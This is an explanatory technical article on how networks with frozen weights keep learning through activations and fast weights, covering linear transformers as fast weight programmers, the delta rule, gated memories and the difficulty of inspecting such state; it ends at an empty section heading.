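# Learning Stored in Activations and Fast Weights, and Why It Is Hard to Inspect

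## How can a network learn when its weights no longer change?

An artificial neural network is a calculation whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by running the network on examples, measuring the error in its answers, and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Developers normally freeze the weights when training ends, so every user of the model runs the same ones.

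Many networks stop learning once their weights are fixed, but some come out of training with weights that encode a way of learning. These networks keep acquiring facts and habits while people use them, and they store what they learn in numbers other than their weights. Someone who examines only the weights will therefore find nothing these networks have learned since training.

### The numbers that change and the numbers that don't

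The weights set during training are called *slow weights*, or parameters. A running network also computes *activations* anew from each input. Most activations are used briefly and then discarded, but some networks carry part of what they compute into the next step. Everything a network carries forward this way is its *state*.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, describe a network with memory by a pair of functions. Without their time subscripts, the pair is:

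y = f_w(x, s)

s′ = g_w(x, s)

Here x is the current input and s is the state left over from the previous step. The function f_w produces the output y, and g_w produces the next state s′, both using the same fixed weights w. Between the network's first step and its thousandth, only the input and s differ. The weights determine how s changes, but its value depends on every input so far. Mikulik and colleagues point out that one can regard such a pair of functions, together with a starting state, as a learning algorithm.

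For the simplest recurrent network (a network that feeds its last state back in as an input), g_w is the single equation s′ = σ(W_R s + W_I x). The matrices W_R and W_I are slow weights, and the function σ squashes each number into a fixed range.

Networks differ in where they keep s. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) compares three arrangements. A recurrent network keeps a fixed-length vector, the *recurrent state*, and overwrites it at every step. A standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a *key-value cache*, which grows by one key vector and one value vector with each token (a word or piece of a word). A *fast weight programmer* keeps a fixed-size matrix, its *fast weights*, which it uses as the weights of one of its own layers and rewrites as it reads.

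In a network with fast weights, some of the weights do change during use, so "the weights are frozen" is true only of the slow weights. This arrangement is not exotic, since Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that linear attention, a common simplification of the transformer, amounts to the same thing.

### The outer loop and the inner loop

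The usual way to build a learning method into weights that are later frozen is *meta-learning*, which means training a system across many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. It involves two processes that run at different speeds. The *outer loop* is ordinary training across tasks, which sets the slow weights. The *inner loop* works within a single task and changes only the state. What the system learns in the inner loop after its slow weights are fixed is called its *lifetime learning*.

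Slot machines are a good test bed for this kind of learning, and researchers have used them heavily in what are called bandit problems. In *RL$^2$*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave a recurrent network a new set of machines in every trial and drew each machine's payout rate at random between 0 and 1. The network played for a fixed number of pulls, then started again with new machines and a blank state. The weights cannot usefully store which machine is best, because the answer changes every trial, and always pulling the leftmost lever pays half the time on average. A procedure for finding the best machine helps in every trial. The outer loop adjusts the weights to raise the total payout over a whole trial, so it pushes them towards such a procedure.

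A network with fixed weights can learn only if it receives the results of its own actions as input. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) fed their network its last action and the reward that followed. When they removed only the reward, performance dropped to chance.

They also ran the test that matters most for the question in this section's title. After 20,000 training episodes of 100 pulls each on pairs of machines, they set the learning rate to zero, which stops all change to the weights, and gave the network 300 new pairs. It still homed in on the better machine. Its losses from playing the worse one came out lower than those of Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard methods that people designed for exactly this problem, though higher than those of Gittins indices, the optimal strategy. (The curves average the best 5 of 100 training configurations,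 so they show what such training can produce and not what it typically produces.)

Duan and colleagues found much the same, with one exception. On 5 machines and 100 pulls, their network collected 78.7 payouts on average, against 78.3 for Gittins indices and 49.9 for random play. On 50 machines and 500 pulls, it fell behind Gittins indices, with 438.9 against 463.7. They then trained the same architecture to imitate play generated by the Gittins method, and it reached the Gittins level. So the state could hold what the task required, and the shortfall came from the outer loop, which had failed to find the better procedure by trial and error.

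The inner loop need not resemble the outer loop. In the slot machine work, the outer loop was a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm that needed thousands of episodes, and the inner loop it produced could tell a good machine from a bad one within a hundred pulls. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of how networks combine familiar parts into new wholes, makes the general point that the inner loop may have its own learning rate, its own update procedure and biases that the outer loop lacks.

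### Two copies and two slot machines

Suppose a developer installs the same trained agent in two places, with identical weights. Each copy faces two slot machines, A and B, and tries each one four times. For copy 1, machine A pays three times and machine B once. For copy 2, machine A pays once and machine B three times.

It is easiest to follow the learner in an idealised form. If each machine either pays or doesn't, and the machines' payout rates have nothing to do with each other, then, as Mikulik and colleagues note, an optimal player need only remember the number of successes and failures on each machine. The state s is then four whole numbers: wins on A, losses on A, wins on B, losses on B. It starts at (0, 0, 0, 0). After each pull, g_w adds one to the matching number. To choose a machine, f_w estimates each payout rate as

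(wins + 1) / (plays + 2)

and picks the higher. The extra 1 and 2 come from a *uniform prior*, the assumption that before any play every payout rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Mathematically that assumption has the same effect as one imaginary win and one imaginary loss on each machine, which keeps three wins in four from counting as a rate of 0.75.

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow weights | w | w |
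| State after eight pulls | (3, 1, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 3, 1) |
| Estimate for A | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Estimate for B | 2/6 = 0.33 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Next choice | A | B |

(Picking the higher estimate is the right move in this case because each copy has tried both machines equally often. With unequal numbers of tries, a good player would sometimes pull the lever it knows less about.)

The copies now do opposite things, although their weight files are identical. No entry in w records that A is the good machine. A tester who tried the agent before installation, with its state at (0, 0, 0, 0), would have found no preference for either machine. Clearing both states makes the copies identical again. The system's designer decides how long the difference lasts. Wang and colleagues cleared the state for each new pair of machines, while Duan and colleagues kept it through several episodes of the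 same problem and cleared it before the next problem.

The weights still determine what the agent concludes from a given experience. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on pairs of machines whose payout rates always sum to one, so evidence that A pays often is also evidence that B pays rarely. Suppose an agent has pulled only A, four times, and won three. If it was trained on unrelated machines, its estimate for B should still be 0.5. If it was trained on the linked pairs, its estimate for B should be 0.33. An auditor who fully understood w could work out which kind of learner this was and predict its choice after any history of pulls, but could not tell from w which history the agent has actually had.

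The network that Wang and colleagues trained on these pairs had 48 recurrent units, each holding an unlabelled decimal number, rather than four labelled counters. Mikulik and colleagues later tested whether those numbers amount to a set of counts.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that a network might store information at two speeds began in brain theory. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) proposed that the signals passing through synapses rapidly switch them on and off. He attributed short-term memory to this fast switching and long-term memory to slower, more conventional changes in the synapses.

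In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave each connection in an artificial network a slow weight for lasting knowledge and a fast weight that decayed towards zero. The effective weight was the sum of the two. After the network had learned 100 random associations, learning 5 unrelated ones damaged the original set. Rehearsing as few as 10 of the old associations restored most of the others, at least early in retraining, because the fast weights temporarily cancelled the damage. The same error-correcting procedure trained both sets of weights, so the network itself did not control what its fast weights stored.

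*Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) used two networks. A slow network, S, learns by gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts weights in ordinary training) to produce weight changes for a fast network, F, whose weights act as the short-term memory. In one experiment, F has to output where a car is parked. It has one input unit for the question and one output unit for each of three parking slots, so it has only three connections. S receives a brief signal when the car parks, mixed with random distractions, and has to set those connections so that F still gives the right answer later. The two networks learned this within 6,000 time steps. The car's location is then stored as a strong connection between the question unit and one of the slot units, which lasts until the car moves. A companion paper, *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, emphasizes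 that this saves units, since one weight can store what would otherwise take a whole unit.

Researchers working on recurrent networks arrived at lifetime learning separately. Cotter and Conwell published "Fixed-weight networks can learn" in 1990, and Conwell later worked with Hochreiter and Younger to make the idea practical at scale in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001). They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with protected memory cells, on one mathematical function after another. At each step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one. They saw an untrained recurrent network as a learning machine with a very poor learning algorithm, which gradient descent could improve. Their trained network, with 5,373 weights, could approximate a new quadratic function from the family it was trained on after about 35 examples. In 2016, Wang's and Duan's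 groups extended the method from functions with known answers to tasks with only rewards. The same year, Ba, Hinton and colleagues revived work on fast weights in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, arguing that there was no good reason to limit networks to fast activations and slow weights with nothing in between.

The inner loop later appeared in language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, tested the model by putting worked examples (typically 10 to 100) into its prompt and asking for the next answer. Accuracy rose with model size, and it rose faster with examples in the prompt than without them. The paper used "meta-learning" for the whole two-loop structure and called the inner loop *in-context learning*, the name most people now use. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still describes an outer loop of gradient training over a broad range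 of tasks and an inner loop that happens while the model is running, with no update to its weights. *AI-GAs* (2019) would extend the outer process further, proposing that an automated search discover the learning algorithms, network architectures and training environments as a route to general AI.

### What it would mean to inspect such a system

Inspecting a system means finding out from its internals, without waiting for it to act, what it has learned and what it will do as a result. For a network that learns during use, this requires examining both the slow weights and the state. The slow weights contain the learning procedure and stay fixed during use. The state contains what the network has learned so far, differs between running copies, and changes with each new input.

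In the slot machine example, the state is trivial to read because it is four numbers whose meanings we chose. Schmidhuber's parking network is nearly as easy, with three connections to look at. In a large trained model, the format of the state comes from training rather than from a designer, and the state may consist of an enormous quantity of unlabelled numbers. Mikulik and colleagues remarked in 2020 that much work on explaining networks looked at their inputs and outputs or at the contents of their memory, while only a few studies had examined the internal dynamics that produce them. This leaves open whether someone who has the slow weights, and perhaps a saved copy of the state, can work out what a system has learned since its training ended, and whether the answer will still be true by the time they have it.

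## How does a linear transformer write its own weights as it reads?

In Schmidhuber's parking experiment, one network set the weights of three connections in another. A linear transformer similarly sets matrices with thousands of entries, and the proof takes a few lines of algebra. The proof starts from ordinary attention, the operation through which a transformer uses earlier tokens to process the current one.

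### From attention to a single matrix

For each token t, an attention layer receives a vector x_t and multiplies it by three matrices of slow weights:

k_t = W_K x_t

v_t = W_V x_t

q_t = W_Q x_t

The *key* k_t works as a label, the *value* v_t as the content that goes with that label, and the *query* q_t as a request that the layer compares with every label so far. The key-value cache holds the keys as a table K_t and the values as a table V_t, with one column per token. The layer's output is

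y_t = V_t softmax(K_tᵀ q_t)

The product K_tᵀ q_t is a list of t scores, each the dot product of one past key with the query. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. Multiplying V_t by these weights gives a weighted average of the stored values.

Now take the softmax out. What remains is a product of three matrices or vectors, and such a product comes out the same wherever the brackets go:

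y_t = V_t (K_tᵀ q_t) = (V_t K_tᵀ) q_t

The softmax had blocked this step, because it needs the scores for one particular query before the values come in. Without it, the layer can multiply values and keys together first, before any query arrives. Call the result W_t. It is the sum, over all tokens so far, of v kᵀ, the *outer product* of a value and its key, which is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is v_i times k_j. Splitting off the newest term of the sum gives

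W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = W_t q_t

The first line is the write and the second is the read. W_t acts as the layer's weights during the read, so it is a fast weight matrix. The slow weights W_K and W_V determine what each token adds to it.

Schlag and colleagues compared these two lines with the outer-product version of Schmidhuber's fast weight programmer and found only two differences. The older network passed the matrix through a squashing function after each write and used the input itself as the query. Ba and colleagues used the same algebra in 2016 to connect one kind of fast weights to attention. Irie and Gershman trace it to a 1964 result by Aizerman and colleagues, who showed that a simple linear classifier gives the same answers whether it stores a weight vector or its training examples.

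### The feature map and the normaliser

Scores without a softmax can be negative, and they don't sum to one. Linear transformers in their usual form repair both problems while keeping the regrouping. Softmax attention scores a key against a query with exp(k·q). A linear transformer uses φ(k)·φ(q) instead, where the *feature map* φ is a function that turns a key or query into another vector, possibly a longer one, with no negative entries. Dividing by the sum of the scores makes them add up to one. The regrouping then works above and below the division line:

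W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t φ(k_t)ᵀ

z_t = z_{t−1} + φ(k_t)

y_t = W_t φ(q_t) / (z_t · φ(q_t))

The state is now a matrix and a vector, z, which supplies the *normaliser* in the last line. Many later designs drop z. Schlag and colleagues found that z grows without bound over long texts and made one of their models unstable. They also found that the model predicted text slightly better without z.

### Where the equivalence stops

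For attention with no softmax, or with scores of the form φ(k)·φ(q), the table version and the matrix version give identical outputs on every input (apart from rounding). Irie and Gershman point out that, without a softmax, a store that grows forever can therefore do no more than a matrix of fixed size. If keys and values have 64 entries each, the tables grow by 128 numbers per token, while the matrix always has 4,096. From the 33rd token on, the tables are larger than the matrix, but the layer gains nothing from the extra numbers.

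The equivalence does not extend to the softmax attention in most current language models. Regrouping needs a score that splits into a part computed from the key alone and a part computed from the query alone. The exponential exp(k·q) splits this way only if the parts are infinitely long. Its series is 1 + k·q + (k·q)²/2 + (k·q)³/6 + …, and each further power needs new features for all the products of that many key entries, so no finite feature map φ reproduces it exactly. A longer φ can come closer, and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* that a linear transformer can approximate softmax attention as closely as one likes if the length of φ is unlimited.

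How much this matters depends on the task. Schlag and colleagues trained English-to-German translators and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better). The Performer, a linear transformer whose feature map uses random numbers to approximate the exponential, scored 27.7 with 512 features, matching the standard transformer, and 24.4 with 64. But Irie and Gershman judge that such approximations do not perform well in practice. Both can be right, because a model translating one sentence at a time never has to store much.

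### Three writes into a two-by-two matrix

As a small example, suppose keys and values have two entries each, W starts as all zeros, and we leave out the feature map and normaliser. The first token writes the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0), and the second writes (0, 2) under (0, 1). Each token does this by adding the outer product of its value and key to W, which becomes [3, 0; 1, 2], with a semicolon between rows. Multiplying W by (1, 0) then returns exactly (3, 1), and multiplying it by (0, 1) returns (0, 2).

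A third token writes the value (1, 1) under the key (0.6, 0.8), which points partly along each of the other two keys. The table shows the result for plain summation and for the delta rule, a corrective write explained below.

| | Matrix | Returned for (1, 0) | Returned for (0, 1) | Returned for (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | | (3, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| After two writes | [3, 0; 1, 2] | (3, 1) | (0, 2) | (1.8, 2.2) |
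| Third write, plain sum | [3.6, 0.8; 1.6, 2.8] | (3.6, 1.6) | (0.8, 2.8) | (2.8, 3.2) |
| Third write, delta rule | [2.52, −0.64; 0.28, 1.04] | (2.52, 0.28) | (−0.64, 1.04) | (1, 1) |

With plain summation, the first key now returns (3.6, 1.6). The dot product of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6, so 0.6 of the new value has leaked into the old answer. The same happens in a matrix of any size. Asking for key i returns

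W k_i = v_i (k_i·k_i) + the sum over all other tokens j of v_j (k_j·k_i)

The first term equals the stored value if the key has length one. The rest is interference, which is guaranteed to be zero, whatever the stored values, only if every other key is orthogonal to k_i, meaning that its dot product with k_i is zero.

A softmax layer would still store all three pairs separately, but its answer could still mix them. For the query (1, 0), the softmax gives the three values weights of 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33, and the output is (1.80, 1.18), which is further from (3, 1) than the linear answer. A longer query gives a better result. For (10, 0), the weight on the first value rises to 0.98 and the output is (2.96, 1.00). The slow weights can learn to produce long queries, and so to pick one stored pair out of many. Lengthening the query doesn't help the linear version. The matrix returns (36, 16), the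 same blend at ten times the size, and with the normaliser it returns (2.25, 1) whatever the query's length.

### How many associations fit

No write rule could have avoided the damage in the last two rows, because the third key equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. A matrix that returns (3, 1) and (0, 2) for the first two keys must return 0.6 × (3, 1) + 0.8 × (0, 2) = (1.8, 2.2) for the third. If it returns (1, 1) instead, it must be wrong for at least one of the first two.

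A d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually orthogonal keys, so a matrix whose keys have d entries can store at most d associations without interference. Adding more makes recall worse.

The feature map can raise the limit by giving the keys more dimensions. Schlag and colleagues propose one that also reduces the overlap between keys. In its smallest form, it turns a key of two numbers into four, with one slot for each combination of signs. The keys (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) overlap, but they become (0.48, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.48, 0, 0), which are orthogonal. Keys with the same signs still share a slot, and the slow weights have to learn to avoid that.

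They tested this limit by having each model read a list of random key-value pairs and then return the value for one of the keys. The model learned which key only after reading the list, so it could not know which pair would matter. Keys had 64 entries. The number of pairs rose from 20 to 600 in steps of 20, and every model was trained from scratch at each size until its error was close to zero or stopped improving. Linear attention with the simplest feature map, which leaves keys at 64 entries, began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Versions of the sign-based map with 128, 256 and 384 entries began to fail as the number of pairs approached the number of entries. Random features never reached zero error. Softmax attention did best, although it too had trouble converging fully above 500 pairs.

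On a task designed to require exact recall of every pair, the failures occur close to where the theory predicts. But when the same researchers doubled the number of features in a small language model, its predictions did not improve. They suggest that language modelling may not depend on exact retrieval.

### Writing only the difference

Plain summation also cannot replace a stored value, even when there is plenty of room. If a token writes a new value under a key already in use, the new value is added to the old one. For example, the store cannot replace "the meeting is at three" with "the meeting is at four".

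The *delta rule*, which Schlag and colleagues took from a 1960 learning rule by Widrow and Hoff, first reads what the memory currently returns for the new key. It then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

W_t = W_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − W_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

The *write strength* β_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the slow weights compute from the current token. In the example, the memory returned (1.8, 2.2) for the third key before the write. The token's value was (1, 1), so at strength 1 the rule wrote the difference, (−0.8, −1.2), and the new key now returns exactly (1, 1). The write also increased the error on the first key, whose returned value changed from (3, 1) to (2.52, 0.28).

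When keys are orthogonal, the delta rule can replace the value under one key without changing the values under the others. Suppose the third token had instead written (5, 5) under the second key, (0, 1). Plain summation would then return (5, 7) for that key, while the delta rule would return (5, 5) and still return (3, 1) for the first key. Schlag and colleagues tested this kind of replacement with lists of 40 pairs that drew on only 20 keys, so many keys received more than one value and only the latest counted. The model using the delta rule learned the task best, and the one using plain summation failed.

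The difference also appears in language models. Schlag and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step (lower is better). On Wikipedia articles, in the larger of two small configurations, a linear transformer scored 33.0 with plain summation and 31.5 with the delta rule, against 29.6 for a standard transformer. When they let the state run on without clearing it, the plain-sum model's perplexity rose above 260, while the delta-rule model's fell to 29.4. A softmax model with a limited window over past tokens needed a state about eight times as large to come near that score (30.1), and did better (25.5) with one almost fifty times as large.

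#### Why the write is a step of gradient descent

The delta rule is also a training step of the ordinary kind. Take the error that the memory makes on the current pair, and halve its square:

L(W) = ½ ‖W k − v‖²

Changing the entry of W in row i and column j changes only the ith output, and it does so in proportion to k_j. The slope of L with respect to that entry is therefore (W k − v)_i × k_j. Collected into a matrix, the slopes are (W k − v) kᵀ. Gradient descent moves W against the slope by a step of size β:

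W − β (W k − v) kᵀ = W + β (v − W k) kᵀ

The right-hand side is the delta rule, with the write strength as the learning rate. The step multiplies the error on the current pair by (1 − β k·k). With a key of length one and β = 1, that factor is zero, so the third key in the example came out exactly right after one step.

Plain summation is also a gradient step, on the loss −v·(W k). This loss falls without limit as the output moves along v, and its gradient does not depend on what W already contains. Writing the first pair twice would therefore make the memory return (6, 2) instead of (3, 1). With the delta rule, the error would be zero the second time, so W would not change.

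In ordinary training, the target is a correct answer from outside the network. When the write is treated as a training step, the slow weights produce the input k, the target v and the learning rate β from the current token, so the layer isn't necessarily learning something true. The step also considers only the current pair, so nothing in it protects earlier ones.

#### What each token leaves behind

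A delta-rule memory is still a sum of outer products, one per token. Yang and colleagues write it as the sum of u_i k_iᵀ, where u_i = β_i (v_i − W_{i−1} k_i). The only change from plain linear attention is that u_i replaces v_i, but u_i depends on what the memory held when token i arrived. In the example, the third token had the value (1, 1) but added (−0.8, −1.2) to the matrix, with the opposite sign in both entries. Someone who saw this write without the matrix it corrected would badly misjudge what the token had stored.

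When keys have length one and the strength is 1, the rule first multiplies the old memory by I − k kᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. This erases whatever the memory returned along the direction k and preserves what it returned along the d − 1 directions orthogonal to k. The rule then writes the new value along k.

Because each write depends on the previous state, the original training method had to process tokens one after another, which makes poor use of modern hardware. Yang and colleagues found a way to process them in chunks and trained a delta-rule model (a *DeltaNet*) with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. On Wikipedia text its perplexity was 16.87, against 16.85 for a softmax transformer of the same size. The DeltaNet was worse than the transformer at extracting requested facts from web pages (49.5 per cent against 66.6) and PDF documents (17.2 per cent against 27.4),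 but better at answering questions about a short passage (37.4 against 31.5). So two models can predict text almost equally well and still differ in how much they can retrieve from what they have just read.

### Gates that clear the memory

DeltaNet replaces old content only where new keys point. It has no way to drop everything at once, for example when one document ends and an unrelated one begins. Other designs, such as Mamba2, keep plain summation but shrink the whole matrix by some factor at every token. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the two. Their rule is often written for a matrix S that is W turned on its side, with keys along the rows, so that the read becomes Sᵀ q:

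S_t = a (I − b k kᵀ) S_{t−1} + b k vᵀ

All of the quantities on the right except S_{t−1} come from the slow weights and the current token. The *decay gate* a lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the whole of the old memory. Near 1 it leaves the memory alone, and the rule is the plain delta rule. Near 0 it clears the memory. The *write gate* b is the write strength from before. For a key of length one, the two gates have these effects on what the memory returns:

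- The current key returns a(1 − b) times its old value plus b times the new one.
- Any key orthogonal to the current one returns a times its old value.

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the third write in the example still makes the new key return (1, 1), but the first key now returns (1.56, 0.44). Even a gate that stays at 0.99 reduces old content to 37 per cent after 100 tokens and to less than 0.01 per cent after 1,000. In gradient descent, a corresponds to *weight decay*, the common practice of shrinking weights slightly at each training step.

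Yang and colleagues compared the three rules in models with 1.3 billion parameters. Each model had to find one item hidden in a long text. The table gives the percentage of items each model found in texts of about 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Write rule | Pass-key in repetitive filler | Number in real essays | Long identifier in real essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | Delta rule, no decay | 99.0 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
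| Mamba2 | Plain sum with decay | 65.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Delta rule with decay | 91.4 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

Repetitive filler gives the memory little to store, so decay does only harm there, and DeltaNet wins. Essays are full of material that might matter later. Without decay it piles up until, in the researchers' account, the stored items overlap and become indistinguishable. The combined rule does best on essays, though it too finds barely a quarter of the long identifiers, and at 8,000 tokens its score on numbers drops from 92.2 to 29.6. (The models trained on texts of 4,000 tokens, so some of that drop may come from unfamiliar length and not from a full memory.)

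Later designs refine the gates. KDA, a layer from the Kimi team, gives each entry of the key its own decay. Bui, Huang and Ying (2026), in *Kalman Delta Networks*, point out that DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and KDA all set the write strength from the current token alone, regardless of how well earlier tokens support the association being changed. An ambiguous sentence about where someone lives should change the stored association less if the text has placed them in Paris many times than if it has done so once. Their networks track uncertainty alongside the matrix and write more strongly where it is high. At 750 million and 1.3 billion parameters, these networks predicted text better than every other fixed-state layer in the comparison. An inspector would have to examine the uncertainties too, because they are part of the state and affect how easily later text can overwrite each association.

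### What an inspector finds in the matrix

A key-value cache uses *separate* storage: column 40 of each table came from token 40, and an inspector can look at it, compare it with its neighbours or delete it. Above the first layer, that column also contains information from earlier tokens, because the vector that produced it already does.

A fast weight matrix has *superposed* storage, meaning that its entry in row i and column j is the sum of v_i k_j over every token the network has read. In the plain-sum example, the top-left entry of 3.6 is the sum of 3 from the first token, 0 from the second and 0.6 from the third, but these contributions cannot be recovered from 3.6 alone. With keys and values of 64 entries each, a text of 1,000 tokens produces 128,000 key and value entries, but the matrix that stores them has only 4,096.

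Information is lost even when the matrix has room to spare. For example, [3, 0; 1, 2] came from two orthogonal keys without any interference, but storing the value (1.8, 2.2) under the key (0.6, 0.8) and then (−2.4, 0.4) under the key (−0.8, 0.6) produces the same matrix. The matrix determines what the layer will return for any given query, so the layer will behave identically from then on in either case. An inspector who has only the matrix cannot tell which pair of tokens the network read, or how many separate facts the matrix holds.

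The direct way to read such a matrix is to multiply it by a key and look at the result, which works well if the inspector knows which keys to try. The example has two directions to check, but in a trained model the slow weights determine the keys, and above the first layer the keys also depend on the surrounding text. Tools that decompose the matrix are meant to avoid this problem by searching for meaningful components without a list of keys.

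An operator can track which token wrote what by saving each key and value as the network writes them. Reversing the algebra of this section then gives the output as a sum over tokens, in which token j contributes its value times k_j·q to the answer to query q. For the delta rule, the operator has to save the corrected values u_j in place of the original values. In their work on parallel training, Yang and colleagues derive a table for DeltaNet that shows how much each earlier token contributes to each output, and they suggest that it could interest people who study how recurrent networks work. The saved record grows by 128 numbers per token for every matrix of the size used above, and the past was summed into a matrix to avoid that growth.

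## What kind of learning runs inside the state?

To interpret a state, an inspector needs to know what its numbers are for, which depends on the learning procedure the outer loop has built into the slow weights. Researchers have proposed two main accounts of this procedure. In the first, a well-trained meta-learner performs Bayesian inference and keeps a running summary of the evidence. In the second, transformers carry out gradient descent in their activations.

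### Why a well-trained learner should keep a summary

The Bayesian account comes from *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. In each training episode, the developer draws a coin, tosses it several times and trains a network to predict each toss from the earlier ones. The developer never tells the network which kind of coin it is.

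Out of 1,000 episodes, about 500 begin with heads, 400 of them with the 80 per cent coin and 100 with the 20 per cent coin. The second toss is also heads in 400 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2 = 340 of the 500, or 68 per cent. So the best prediction after one head is 0.68, and training pushes the network towards it. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After one head, the probability of holding the 80 per cent coin is 0.8, so the probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Nobody has to program the rule into the network, because the training episodes already occur in the proportions the rule gives.

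This works for any family of tasks. The training loss is the average of −log π, where π is the probability the network gave the sequence that occurred. This loss is lowest when π matches how often each sequence occurs across the family, and predictions from those frequencies are exactly the Bayesian ones. Ortega and colleagues assume that training reaches this minimum, that the network can represent the best predictor, and that every episode starts from the same state.

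Earlier tosses can affect a prediction only through the state, so the state must contain a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the past that is as useful for the task as the whole past. For the two coins, the number of heads minus the number of tails is enough, because each head multiplies the odds on the 80 per cent coin by four and each tail divides them by four. If the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, the network needs both counts, and its best estimate comes from the slot machine player's formula, (wins + 1) / (plays + 2). Networks trained on different bags of coins therefore need different summaries of the same tosses.

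The loss does not require the summary to be as short as possible. Ortega and colleagues point out that in practice it often isn't, and that two training runs from different random starting weights can store different things. Their theory also does not determine what happens on sequences longer than those in training. They trained an LSTM with 20 cells on sequences of ten coin tosses and plotted its states along the two directions in which the states varied most. The points formed a lattice much like the grid of head and tail counts that the theory predicts.

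### Comparing two learners from the inside

A plot that looks right is weak evidence, so Mikulik and colleagues set out to measure how closely networks resemble optimal solutions, using 14 tasks where those solutions are known. In ten, the network predicts the next item in a sequence of coin tosses, draws from three categories, or numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) or exponential distribution. The other four are slot machine problems with two machines, whose payouts are either win-or-lose or Gaussian. Every episode lasts 20 steps. The networks were LSTMs with 32 units for prediction and 256 for the slot machines. An LSTM carries two numbers forward per unit, so the states had 64 or 512 numbers, while the optimal solutions need two to four.

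To compare them, the researchers borrowed the idea of *simulation* from theoretical computer science. It applies to state machines, meaning anything with a state, an update rule like g_w and an output rule like f_w. Machine M simulates machine N if there is a map φ from N's states to M's states that meets two conditions:

- Whenever N moves from one state to another on some input, M moves between the corresponding states on the same input.
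- N and M give the same output in corresponding states.

Two machines can both predict tosses of a coin with unknown bias but store different information. The counter stores only the number of heads and tails, while the recorder stores the full list of tosses. The counter simulates the recorder, because every list has a definite pair of counts. The recorder does not simulate the counter, because the state "two heads, one tail" would have to correspond to a single list, and the recorder could hold HHT, HTH or THH depending on the order of the tosses. Two machines count as equivalent only if each simulates the other, so these two are not equivalent.

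Exact correspondence is too much to ask of an LSTM with 64 decimal numbers, so Mikulik and colleagues measured how nearly it holds:

1. They fed the same inputs to the network and the optimal player. For slot machines, both received the trained network's own actions and rewards.
2. They compressed the LSTM's state to as many numbers as the optimal player has, keeping the directions in which the state varied most. In the trained networks these captured 88 to 97 per cent of the variance.
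3. They trained a small neural network to act as φ on 500 episodes, and tested it on 500 others.

The test gives two numbers. *State dissimilarity* is the mean squared difference between the mapped state and the target machine's actual state. *Output dissimilarity* is the difference between the original machine's output and the output the target machine computes from the mapped state. In prediction tasks, this difference is measured with KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In slot machine tasks, it is the difference in reward.

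### What the comparison found

The table gives the median over ten training runs for a coin of unknown bias and for two win-or-lose machines, with every bias and payout rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. Lower is better. (The slot machine figures appear to be rewards per pull, since random play would lose far more than 0.109 over a whole episode.)

| Measure | Coin, untrained | Coin, trained | Machines, untrained | Machines, trained |
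|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in behaviour from the optimal player | 3.178 | 0.006 | 0.109 | 0.005 |
| Network mapped into optimal player: state | 0.343 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.023 |
| Network mapped into optimal player: output | 0.162 | 0.0006 | 0.114 | 0.002 |
| Optimal player mapped into network: state | 0.209 | 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| Optimal player mapped into network: output | 0.152 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.104 |

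The trained networks behave almost exactly like the optimal players. The third row is the best evidence about what goes on inside them. If we translate a trained network's state into counts and give the counts to the optimal player, the player makes nearly the same predictions and choices as the network. So the network's state contains the sufficient statistic, and its outputs depend on the statistic in nearly the right way.

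The fourth and fifth rows test the opposite translation, from counts into a network state. For the slot machines, the mapped state looks close, but the trained network's performance then differs from the optimal player's by 0.104, a larger gap than the untrained network shows. With the wider Gaussian payouts, the gap is 0.430, about as large as the 0.415 between the optimal player and an untrained network playing by itself. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the trained networks behave partly like the recorder and store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different states. The mapping procedure may add to the problem, because it sets two to four directions of the network's state from the counts and fills in the rest with averages, which erases anything the network stores there. Whatever the cause, an inspector could read these networks' beliefs from the state but could not reliably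 set the state to represent a chosen belief.

#### Why state similarity is not enough

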